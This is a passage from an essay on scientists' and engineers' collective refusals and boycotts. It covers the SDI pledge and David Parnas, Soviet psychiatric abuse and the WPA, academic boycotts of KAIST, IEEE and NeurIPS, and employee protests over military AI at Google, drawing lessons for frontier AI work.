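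Laboratories in allied countries could have taken work that Americans turned down, and the British government agreed in December 1985 to take part in SDI research. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reports that more than 500 British scientists, 22 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, pledged to refuse SDI money. A trade union for researchers and technicians campaigned to keep SDI contracts out of British laboratories because it did not want defence to draw jobs away from domestic research. In Canada, 750 faculty members signed a national petition that called SDI an escalation of the arms race and a breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

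### David Parnas resigns

Officials could dismiss many of the signatories as opponents of military research in general, but not David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for years on software for American military aircraft. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel on the computers that would direct the battle. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter.

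The essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), start by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so engineers can test some cases and infer the rest. Software can be in an enormous number of separate states, and one mistake can produce a completely different result. Programmers make software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and correcting it in use.

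Nobody could test SDI's software realistically, and a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could correct an error. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. They also could not know which of their own sensors and computers would survive. Parnas concluded that the United States could never trust the system, so nuclear weapons would remain a threat. He also rejected the argument that researchers should take the money because it would produce some good science, since he thought military funding was an inefficient way to pay for research.

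Other computer scientists disagreed with him. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, complained that the critics were speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. Bowyer (2002) recounts that Chuck Seitz, who stayed on the panel, argued in a debate at MIT that the software was feasible. The panel finished its work without Parnas. In its report, the panel acknowledged limits on how complex and reliable software could be, and advised against designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards, but it still thought a better design could make the task manageable.

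In December Parnas told a congressional committee that nobody could trust the software, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). The office could replace his skills, but his resignation gave politicians a technical argument from someone with no general objection to weapons. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that he had expected to lose all his military contracts but had not. His fear was reasonable, since a senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had told the Senate that he was not keen to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

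### Money and staff after the pledge

SDI's budget grew throughout the campaign. Its Pentagon funding rose from $1.4 billion in 1985 to $2.7 billion in 1986 and $3.2 billion in 1987, when it made up almost 9% of the department's research and development money, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Congress still gave Reagan much less than the $3.7 billion he requested for 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for ‘Star Wars’ Research*) and the $4.8 billion he requested for 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Committee Cuts ‘Star Wars’ Funding*).

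These cuts are the best evidence that the pledge had an effect, but the evidence is weak. Congress had cut the request for 1985 by about a fifth before the pledge existed. It then cut the next two requests by about 27% and 33%. By then it was also under pressure to reduce a large budget deficit, and many members thought SDI would damage arms control. Opposition from well-known physicists probably made it easier for sceptical members to vote for cuts, though nobody can say how much of the cuts it accounts for.

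The pledge did not leave the programme short of applicants. In the first months of 1986 the SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had money for only 10% of them. If nine-tenths of the applicants had withdrawn, the office could still have spent all of that money, although the research might have been worse. James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, said that most signatories worked in fields that did not matter to SDI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but very little of the programme's research was basic. Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the pledge's organisers, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

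Some of them were at Cornell, where part of the campaign had begun. The director of its electrical engineering department estimated in 1985 that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. A researcher like him could take the money without caring whether missile defence ever worked.

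Physicists were also more divided about research than the pledge suggested. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that opposed space weapons, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying a missile defence by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many who agreed with the signatories about the weapon evidently still supported studying it.

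Some critics of SDI also objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the boycotters' concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. Opponents of SDI at Cornell at first wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. The pledge largely avoided these problems because it bound only those who signed it, although a graduate student in a department where nearly everyone had signed might still have felt pressure.

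According to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted, and 57% of them supported a resolution that the society, as an organisation, would lend SDI no support. The resolution barred the society's representatives from seeking SDI money for it, but members could still apply for themselves.

A frontier AI company would have more trouble replacing its senior researchers than the SDI office had replacing physicists, so a similar pledge might slow the work, although the 1986 pledge did not noticeably do so. But the most important signatories would be company employees, who would be risking their jobs, whereas the professors had risked only a grant.

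### Psychiatric detention in the Soviet Union

Soviet psychiatrists could have a political opponent locked up indefinitely without proof that he had committed a crime, which a court could not do on its own. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* (1990) describes the usual procedure. The police arrested a dissident for a political offence such as anti-Soviet agitation and sent him for a compulsory examination, often at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. Psychiatrists there declared him mentally ill, and a court committed him in his absence to a special hospital run by the Interior Ministry, where staff could control his behaviour with drugs.

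The doctors often relied on a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed illness that could be present without obvious symptoms. Some followers of the psychiatrist who devised it counted an excessive regard for the West as a sign of the disease. *Political Abuse of Psychiatry* (van Voren, 2009) reports that about a third of Soviet political prisoners were in psychiatric hospitals.

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled copies of psychiatric reports on well-known detainees to the West and asked psychiatrists there to discuss them at their next world congress. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), whose members are national societies, met in Mexico City that year and did not take up the subject. Over the next six years more documents and former detainees reached the West, and members of the American and British societies pressed those societies to act.

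In September 1976 Soviet officials warned that campaigners were preparing to condemn the Soviet Union at the next congress, shortly before the 60th anniversary of the October Revolution, according to a document in the Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017). Before the congress, Soviet psychiatrists travelled round Eastern Europe to agree a common position.

### Honolulu, withdrawal and return

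Delegates at the 1977 congress in Honolulu approved the Declaration of Hawaii, an ethical code under which psychiatrists must not take part in compulsory treatment of people who are not ill. The code named no country, so everyone could support it, including the Soviet delegation. A British resolution condemning the Soviet Union passed by only 90 votes to 88. Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat* reports that the Polish and Romanian delegates stayed away from the vote, which may have decided the result. An American proposal for a committee to investigate complaints from any country passed by 121 to 66.

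The Soviet Health Ministry, in its account in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017), claimed a moral victory and complained that the voting system gave each society between one and 30 votes, depending on how much it paid towards the WPA's budget. The complaint had some substance, because rich Western societies had many votes and the Soviet Union might well have won if each society had had one. A censure that passes by two votes under such rules is easier for its target to dismiss as Cold War politics.

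Western psychiatric societies then sent the Soviet society lists of patients they believed to be sane and asked it to explain each case. After long negotiations they received only superficial answers. Several societies wanted the next congress, due in Vienna in 1983, to expel the Soviet society. It resigned that January, complaining of a "slanderous campaign". Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, later thought that expulsion would have passed in a close vote. *Athens and beyond* (1989) calls expulsion a virtual certainty. At Vienna, the British society, the Royal College of Psychiatrists, proposed to welcome the Soviet psychiatrists back once they cooperated sincerely and there was concrete evidence of improvement.

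The Soviet society returned to the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) in October 1989, at the congress in Athens. In March, the WPA's executive committee had voted 4–0 for provisional readmission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Psychiatry Group May Readmit Soviets* (1989). At first the Soviet delegation would say only that abuse "could have taken place". Western doctors then told Yury Reshetov, the Foreign Ministry official running the delegation, to admit political abuse or stay outside the association. He agreed to a statement that abuse had occurred, partly for political reasons. The Soviet society also withdrew its accusation of slander.

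The assembly voted 291 to 45 for readmission, with 19 abstentions. It required the Soviet society to accept an inspection within a year, and agreed to meet again to consider suspension if the inspectors found continuing political abuse. Most of the Soviet press left out these conditions. Soon afterwards a Soviet delegate asked the WPA to change "occurred" to "may have occurred", and the WPA's leaders refused. The assembly also admitted a small independent association of Soviet psychiatrists, without conditions, although the authorities had refused its members visas to attend.

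### What the association changed

The timing suggests that the WPA did not stop the abuse on its own. The number of known political prisoners in Soviet psychiatric hospitals stayed between 200 and 300 for many years before 1986, so neither the vote in Honolulu nor the withdrawal in 1983 visibly reduced it. The authorities released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began his reforms. They released another 30 to 40 in 1988 and 1989, during and after negotiations over a visit by American psychiatrists.

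Those negotiations were between the US State Department and the Soviet Foreign Ministry, which wanted better relations with the West. Reddaway, a political scientist who travelled with the American delegation, told Congress in *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (1989) that politicians had imposed a timid reform on a hostile Health Ministry. The senior psychiatrists were resisting because they expected serious reform to remove them from power. *Cold war in psychiatry* (van Voren, 2010), a history that uses Soviet and East German secret police files, also dates the end of the abuse to the Foreign Ministry's intervention.

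But the Foreign Ministry needed a reason to care about psychiatry in particular. Reddaway calls psychiatric abuse one of the ugliest blemishes on the country's image in the West, and two decades of campaigning by dissidents and foreign doctors had helped make it one. The WPA had also given the ministry a definite goal, readmission. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016), written by a campaigner with 35 years' experience of these cases, concludes that isolation worked because loss of face played an important part.

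The American visit offers some evidence that outside pressure could get patients released. Before or during it, the authorities discharged 17 of the 33 hospital patients on the delegation's list. One delegate, quoted by Psychiatric News, called this "the most miraculous recovery from mental illness ever visited upon a country". The delegation found no mental disorder in several of the patients who were still in hospital. Five of them remained there for months, and the authorities released four only at the time of the Athens congress. The vote on readmission probably influenced that timing.

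Human Rights Watch thought that the WPA had given up its leverage too early. The doctors responsible for the abuse were still in charge in 1990, and the conditional return had largely removed their incentive to reform. The executive committee had voted for provisional readmission months before the Americans published their findings. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the abuse almost disappeared with it, so nobody found out whether the conditions would have been enough to end it.

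Isolation also worked in an unusual setting, where a few senior psychiatrists controlled all foreign contact and valued the status it gave them, while ordinary doctors had no foreign contacts to lose. Cases of political abuse of psychiatry have reappeared in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan this century. Van Voren recommends more contact, training and translation, because ordinary psychiatrists can now learn from colleagues abroad. Other bodies still expel members, and the European psychologists' federation, EFPA, removed the Russian Psychological Society in June 2022.

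### What computing's professional bodies can do

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) could embarrass a government because its members were national societies, and the state controlled the Soviet one. The main computing bodies have individual members, so if the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expelled a researcher at an AI company, the company would lose nothing.

In its 2018 code of ethics, the ACM tells members to report signs of risk that might cause harm, and accepts that they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. It lets members use their own ethical judgement to decide whether to accept an assignment. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must either reassess it frequently or not deploy it. This rule arguably covers frontier AI models.

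The IEEE, the largest engineering body, requires its members to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. It has no explicit rule on refusing work. The BCS, Britain's chartered body for computing, asks members to have due regard for public health, security and wellbeing, but forbids them to disclose confidential information without their employer's or client's permission, unless legislation requires it. A BCS member who discovers a dangerous flaw therefore has a clearer duty to raise it inside the company than outside.

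The ACM can expel members and bar people from its conferences and publications, and the BCS can withdraw chartered status, which some employers value. But AI work needs no licence, so employers need not ask whether a candidate belongs to a professional body, and many AI researchers probably don't belong to one. A professional code may still help someone who refuses a task, because she can cite it to show her manager that her objection is more than a personal preference, but her professional body cannot protect her job.

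Parnas spent much of his later career trying to change this. In *Professional responsibilities of software engineers* (Parnas, 1994), he observed that people often enter the field without an engineering education or professional registration. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the ACM opposed licensing as premature. A national licensing examination followed in the United States in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the organisers dropped it in 2019.

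### Engineers and auditors who can refuse to sign

A licensed engineer in the United States can hold up a project she thinks is unsafe, a power that ACM members lack. For many buildings and bridges, the authorities will not approve plans without a licensed engineer's seal. If she declines to seal a design, work cannot lawfully begin until the owner changes the plans or finds another engineer willing to take responsibility. A second engineer who seals a bad design can lose the licence, and with it the right to do such work. However, most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing. Most AI staff would fall under that exemption even if states licensed their occupation.

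Financial auditors have a similar power over companies that sell shares to the public, because these companies must publish audited accounts. An auditor who distrusts the figures can withhold a clean opinion or resign. In the United States, the company must announce a resignation, and the auditor must write a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's explanation. Before accepting the job, a new auditor has to ask the previous one what went wrong.

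In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, and wrote that it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared. The company's shares fell by about a third in a day. It hired another auditor within a month and filed the overdue accounts the following February, and a committee of its board reported finding no fraud. Even a refusal with legal force may only delay a company. But the resignation made investors demand an explanation, which an engineer's private objection would not have done.

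By late 2026, auditors of frontier AI models appeared to have no comparable power. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report, but it could not delay a model's release by withholding approval. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state made a release depend on an auditor's approval. Under the EU's AI Act, independent bodies can refuse to certify certain high-risk products, such as some biometric systems, but general-purpose models do not need certification.

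The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in 2023, has tried to set common standards for AI auditors. Membership is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's terms can hire another or evaluate the model itself. If an auditor resigns from auditing a frontier AI company, the company has no general duty to announce it, and the auditor can publish its reasons only as far as its contract allows.

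## Academic boycotts: KAIST, IEEE and NeurIPS

Researchers have also withheld cooperation from universities and from their own learned societies. Three such disputes each led to a concession within days. In 2018, AI researchers in 30 countries and territories threatened to boycott a South Korean university over weapons research. In 2019 and 2026, Chinese scientists protested against American organisations that had excluded some of their colleagues because of US sanctions.

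### The threat against KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, wrote that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, which find and destroy targets without human control. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. The centre's four projects were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object-tracking software.

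On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty against such weapons, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister asking for an explanation of the centre's purpose. It sent a copy to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Australia, also wrote to Shin. Neither the Campaign nor Walsh seems to have received an answer. Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott, according to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*.

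In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) promised to boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The 57 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. None of the signatories worked in South Korea. They did not ask KAIST to close the centre or end its contract with Hanwha.

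The researchers announced the boycott on 4 April, and KAIST responded within hours, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Shin denied any intention of building killer robots. He promised that KAIST would do no research contrary to human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control (Times Higher Education, *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, 2018). The next day, the university said it would continue to work with Hanwha (Park, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, 2018). Walsh consulted the other signatories and called off the boycott on 9 April.

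The boycott lasted five days, so KAIST can have lost very little collaboration. Publicity may have mattered more. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that Shin had left private letters unanswered for about a month, and that KAIST issued its denial after a journalist contacted it.

### Whether KAIST kept its promise

The researchers had no way to check what KAIST did next, because Shin offered no inspections or regular reports. He also did not define meaningful human control. Walsh saw two significant concessions in Shin's reply but, according to NDTV, told reporters it was unclear how anyone could keep such control over an unmanned submarine. Radio signals barely travel through seawater, so a submerged vessel has to make many decisions without an operator.

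The promise may also have required no change at KAIST, which may never have planned to build a fully autonomous weapon. South Korea's government had told a UN meeting in 2015 that it was wary of such weapons. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley who signed the letter, told Hsu that the reply was the best they could hope for short of KAIST repudiating the contract. He added that many signatories wanted to monitor the university's work.

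By June, KAIST had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). Its military research still grew. In 2019 KAIST won a seven-year project to host another defence AI centre. In 2023 it opened a laboratory with Hanwha Aerospace to develop autonomous military vehicles for rough ground (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). Another arms maker, LIG Nex1, takes part in KAIST's centre for swarms of unmanned systems.

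None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise, since a vehicle that finds its own route need not choose its own targets. A later agreement comes closer to breaking that promise. In July 2025 Hanwha Systems signed up KAIST and more than ten other partners to work on defence AI. The company plans software that analyses threats and helps commanders select weapons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. A commander who approves every suggestion in two seconds arguably has no meaningful control, but the 2018 letter's signatories have no right to see how the software works.

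### IEEE and the Huawei reviewers

The next year the IEEE, the engineering society, became the target of a protest. On 16 May 2019 the US Department of Commerce added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organisation certain American goods, software or technical information needs a licence. The IEEE emailed its journal editors, telling them to stop using Huawei staff as peer reviewers, the experts who assess a paper before publication. A screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019), and the society confirmed the ban on 29 May.

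The lawyers' worry was understandable. In its later guidance, the IEEE (2019) explained that an email or even a conversation can count as an export, that the rules apply to an American society's meetings abroad, and that offenders can go to prison. Manuscripts under review are not yet public, so an editor who emailed one to a Huawei engineer might seem to be exporting technical information without a licence. Huawei staff could still submit papers and attend conferences, because those activities involved information that was public or soon would be.

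Chinese scientists objected mainly on principle, and China Daily described widespread protests about the politicisation of science. Haixia Zhang, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the editorial boards of two IEEE journals. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computing, suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's communications society.

They also had a good legal argument. The export rules do not cover published information, and they count a manuscript as published once its author sends it to a journal's reviewers with the intention of making it public. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification and learned that the controls did not apply to its publishing. On 2 June it let Huawei staff review and edit again. RICentral's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* quotes an IEEE statement saying its first approach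 had been "motivated solely by our desire to protect our volunteers" and members from legal risk.

The society had faced a similar problem before. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. This let the IEEE's journals keep reviewing and editing such papers.

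Export law did not change between the ban and its withdrawal, and the IEEE could have asked its question before excluding anyone. The protests probably made it ask sooner. But if the department had answered differently, the IEEE could not lawfully have restored the reviewers, however many people resigned.

### NeurIPS and the sanctions database

A similar but larger dispute followed in 2026 at NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference in machine learning. A foundation in California runs the conference, although the 2026 meeting was to take place in Sydney. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook barring papers from institutions under US sanctions.

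American law did require part of this. The US Treasury keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals", such as drug traffickers and members of terrorist groups, with whom Americans may not do business. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing as services the foundation may not provide to anyone on this list. Earlier conferences had applied the same rule, according to Baptista. But the new handbook linked to a search tool covering many more organisations, including Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. The Treasury had put these companies in its database because Americans may not invest in their shares, which does not prevent a conference from reviewing their papers.

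On 25 March the CCF called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it. If the conference did not back down, the CCF would remove it from a list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities often consult when judging researchers' work. The Chinese Association of Automation issued a similar call the next day, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report in Chinese state media. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, also refused to review.

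The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the country's largest federation of scientific and technical professionals and works under the leadership of the Communist Party. In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, CAST then stopped paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own grants.

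NeurIPS apologised the same day. It replaced the link, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to exclude more people than the law required (NeurIPS, 2026). The mistaken rule had stood for four days, and papers were not due until May, so it probably excluded nobody.

NeurIPS had good reason to hurry, because it could hardly claim to represent its field without researchers in China. Chinese institutions presented more papers there than American ones in 2025, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Researchers at Carnegie China, a think tank, traced 10,280 of that year's authors and found that about 4,100 worked in China and 3,500 in the United States, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports.

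CAST did not lift its measures after the apology. In April an experienced Chinese reviewer told The Wire China that many of his peers would stay away because a paper at NeurIPS might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. It is unclear how many did. The conference was due to open on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, and its organisers included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. According to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, Liu Tieyan would be the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

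### Why the targets gave way so quickly

All three targets could give the protesters most of what they wanted without giving up much. KAIST had to make a promise, the IEEE had to restore some volunteers, and NeurIPS had to correct a web link and a few lines of text. None of them lost a contract or changed how it earned money. The unsuccessful boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, by contrast, threatened its publisher's income from readers.

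The people who signed the KAIST letter also risked very little. They worked for other universities, so Shin could not dismiss them or cut their pay, and few of them probably needed to visit KAIST that spring. Researchers who boycotted NeurIPS had more to lose, since a young researcher can build a career on a few papers there. CAST responded by making the boycott less attractive to break. A Chinese scientist who submitted a paper anyway might get less credit for it, so even those who did not support the boycott had a reason to join it.

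The boycotts worked partly through reputation. A university needs foreign partners, and a journal or conference needs good authors and unpaid reviewers, who can all withdraw at once without a ballot or a strike fund. A frontier AI company depends much less on outside academics, but it does recruit at conferences such as NeurIPS, so professors might eventually cause it some trouble by refusing to take its sponsorship or recommend their students.

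A boycott this broad can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The KAIST letter covered the whole university, which had 60 professors working on AI and many more in other subjects. Russell told Hsu that he normally has misgivings about boycotts but supported this one because AI researchers had already shown broad opposition to autonomous weapons. The five-day boycott did no visible damage, but a year-long one might have harmed doctoral students with no connection to Hanwha.

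### Governments behind the societies

The Chinese protesters won only what American law already permitted. NeurIPS still turns away anyone on the Treasury's narrower list, and moving the meeting to Australia does not change that as long as the foundation is American. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least say whether they had asked for an exemption, and that he would be happy to see conferences leave the United States. A foundation in another country might escape some American rules, but it would still need to protect its American staff and sponsors.

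State backing made the Chinese boycott stronger but harder to stop. Walsh and his colleagues could end theirs with an email once they had their answer, while Chinese scientists had to wait for CAST, which had aims beyond the disputed rule. The Wire China reports that scientific bodies including CAST approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, argued online that Chinese researchers could not always let their fate depend on rules written by others.

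If many researchers agree with him, the field may split into a Chinese half and an American one. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019, long before the NeurIPS dispute. American scientists also blame visa restrictions and US investigations of researchers of Chinese heritage for the decline. The boycott probably deepened an existing division. That could make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to one day refuse the same dangerous work, because people who never meet will find it harder to trust each other's promises.

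But Chinese researchers do not always follow their professional bodies. The CCF had also downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, in its list. Chinese authors still submitted more papers to the 2026 meeting than authors from any other country, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. Many of them missed the event because they could not get visas.

### The 2018 weapons pledge and the UN talks

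Researchers and NGOs were already working towards a treaty on autonomous weapons when the KAIST dispute began. In 2015, Walsh and the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a ban on these weapons, and thousands of researchers signed it. In July 2018, three months after the KAIST boycott, the institute used the IJCAI conference in Stockholm to launch a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch.

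The institute wrote a common text, collected signatures in dozens of countries and presented them to journalists together, which a scattered group of professors could not easily have done themselves. But the pledge had no inspectors or penalties, and each signatory decided for itself whether a product fell under it. DeepMind signed, and in 2025 its parent company, Google, dropped its own commitment not to build AI for weapons. That change shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary promise, though it did not necessarily breach the pledge, which covers only weapons that select and attack people without human control.

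Governments had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. By April 2018, 22 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A country can favour negotiations without wanting a complete ban, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but support for some kind of rule had grown.

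The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November the conference gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

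Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had settled for just talking about the issue while the weapons enabled atrocities. His frustration is understandable, since the result came 11 years after the open letter and doesn't limit any weapon. Still, the experts' mandate now covers the instrument itself rather than only the elements of a possible one.

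Researchers had much less to withhold from the American and Russian governments than from KAIST. Both countries have their own laboratories and arms companies, and neither needs visits from foreign professors. People who want to slow military AI by refusing to help with it have more leverage if they work for a company that supplies it.

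## Employee letters against military AI at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Google employees successfully opposed a Pentagon contract in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against it and the company let the contract expire. In 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI wrote more letters about military AI, but both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon much broader than the one Google had given up.

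### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. The company described the work as non-offensive, but the analysis was part of the military's targeting, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

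The staff letter became public in April 2018. The signatories asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* counts roughly 4,000 signatures, nearly 5% of the workforce at the time. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following March.

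A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, other technology meant mainly to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work for armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying the work might not fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

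The letter did not stop Maven, which Palantir took over and expanded. The US military and NATO's operational command now use Palantir's version, and Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million for it over five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Lovely notes that Maven also became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models on classified work.

JS Tan, who organises technology workers and has co-written a book about them, thinks the letter succeeded by drawing public attention. He told Smith in an interview for Truthout that companies then had a progressive image, and that staff embarrassed them by publicising contracts that contradicted it. Many staff groups copied the method. Tan says executives eventually tired of employees telling them how to run their businesses and began to retaliate.

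### The end of the weapons commitment

Google returned to defence work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 its Gemini models were available to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified networks.

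Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the change. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reports his argument that several companies now had frontier models and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend the country. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that no military would use their technology. Lovely recounts that when a journalist asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to keep working on advanced AI, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty.

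Google's staff had won a published policy in 2018, but the company could change it whenever it liked. They had no contract or collective agreement that let them enforce its principles or required Google to consult them before changing it.

### The Nimbus protests and dismissals

Google changed how it treated protesters before it changed its principles. On 16 April 2024, employees from the No Tech for Apartheid campaign occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google has maintained that it did not intend Nimbus for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

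Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week, after investigating further. Early news reports therefore give 28, while later accounts such as Lovely's give the total of about 50. Clarissa Redwine, Tan's co-author, told Smith that the company fired people who had only been watching. Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption.

Some of the dismissed employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to act together. Their case was legally difficult because their protest was mainly about a customer rather than their own working conditions, and because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers may dismiss workers who occupy the workplace.

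The dismissals gave other employees a reason to keep quiet, but they also drew attention to the contract. Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer at DeepMind in London, first heard of Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later joined the campaign. Organising inside Google had become harder, however. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

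### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

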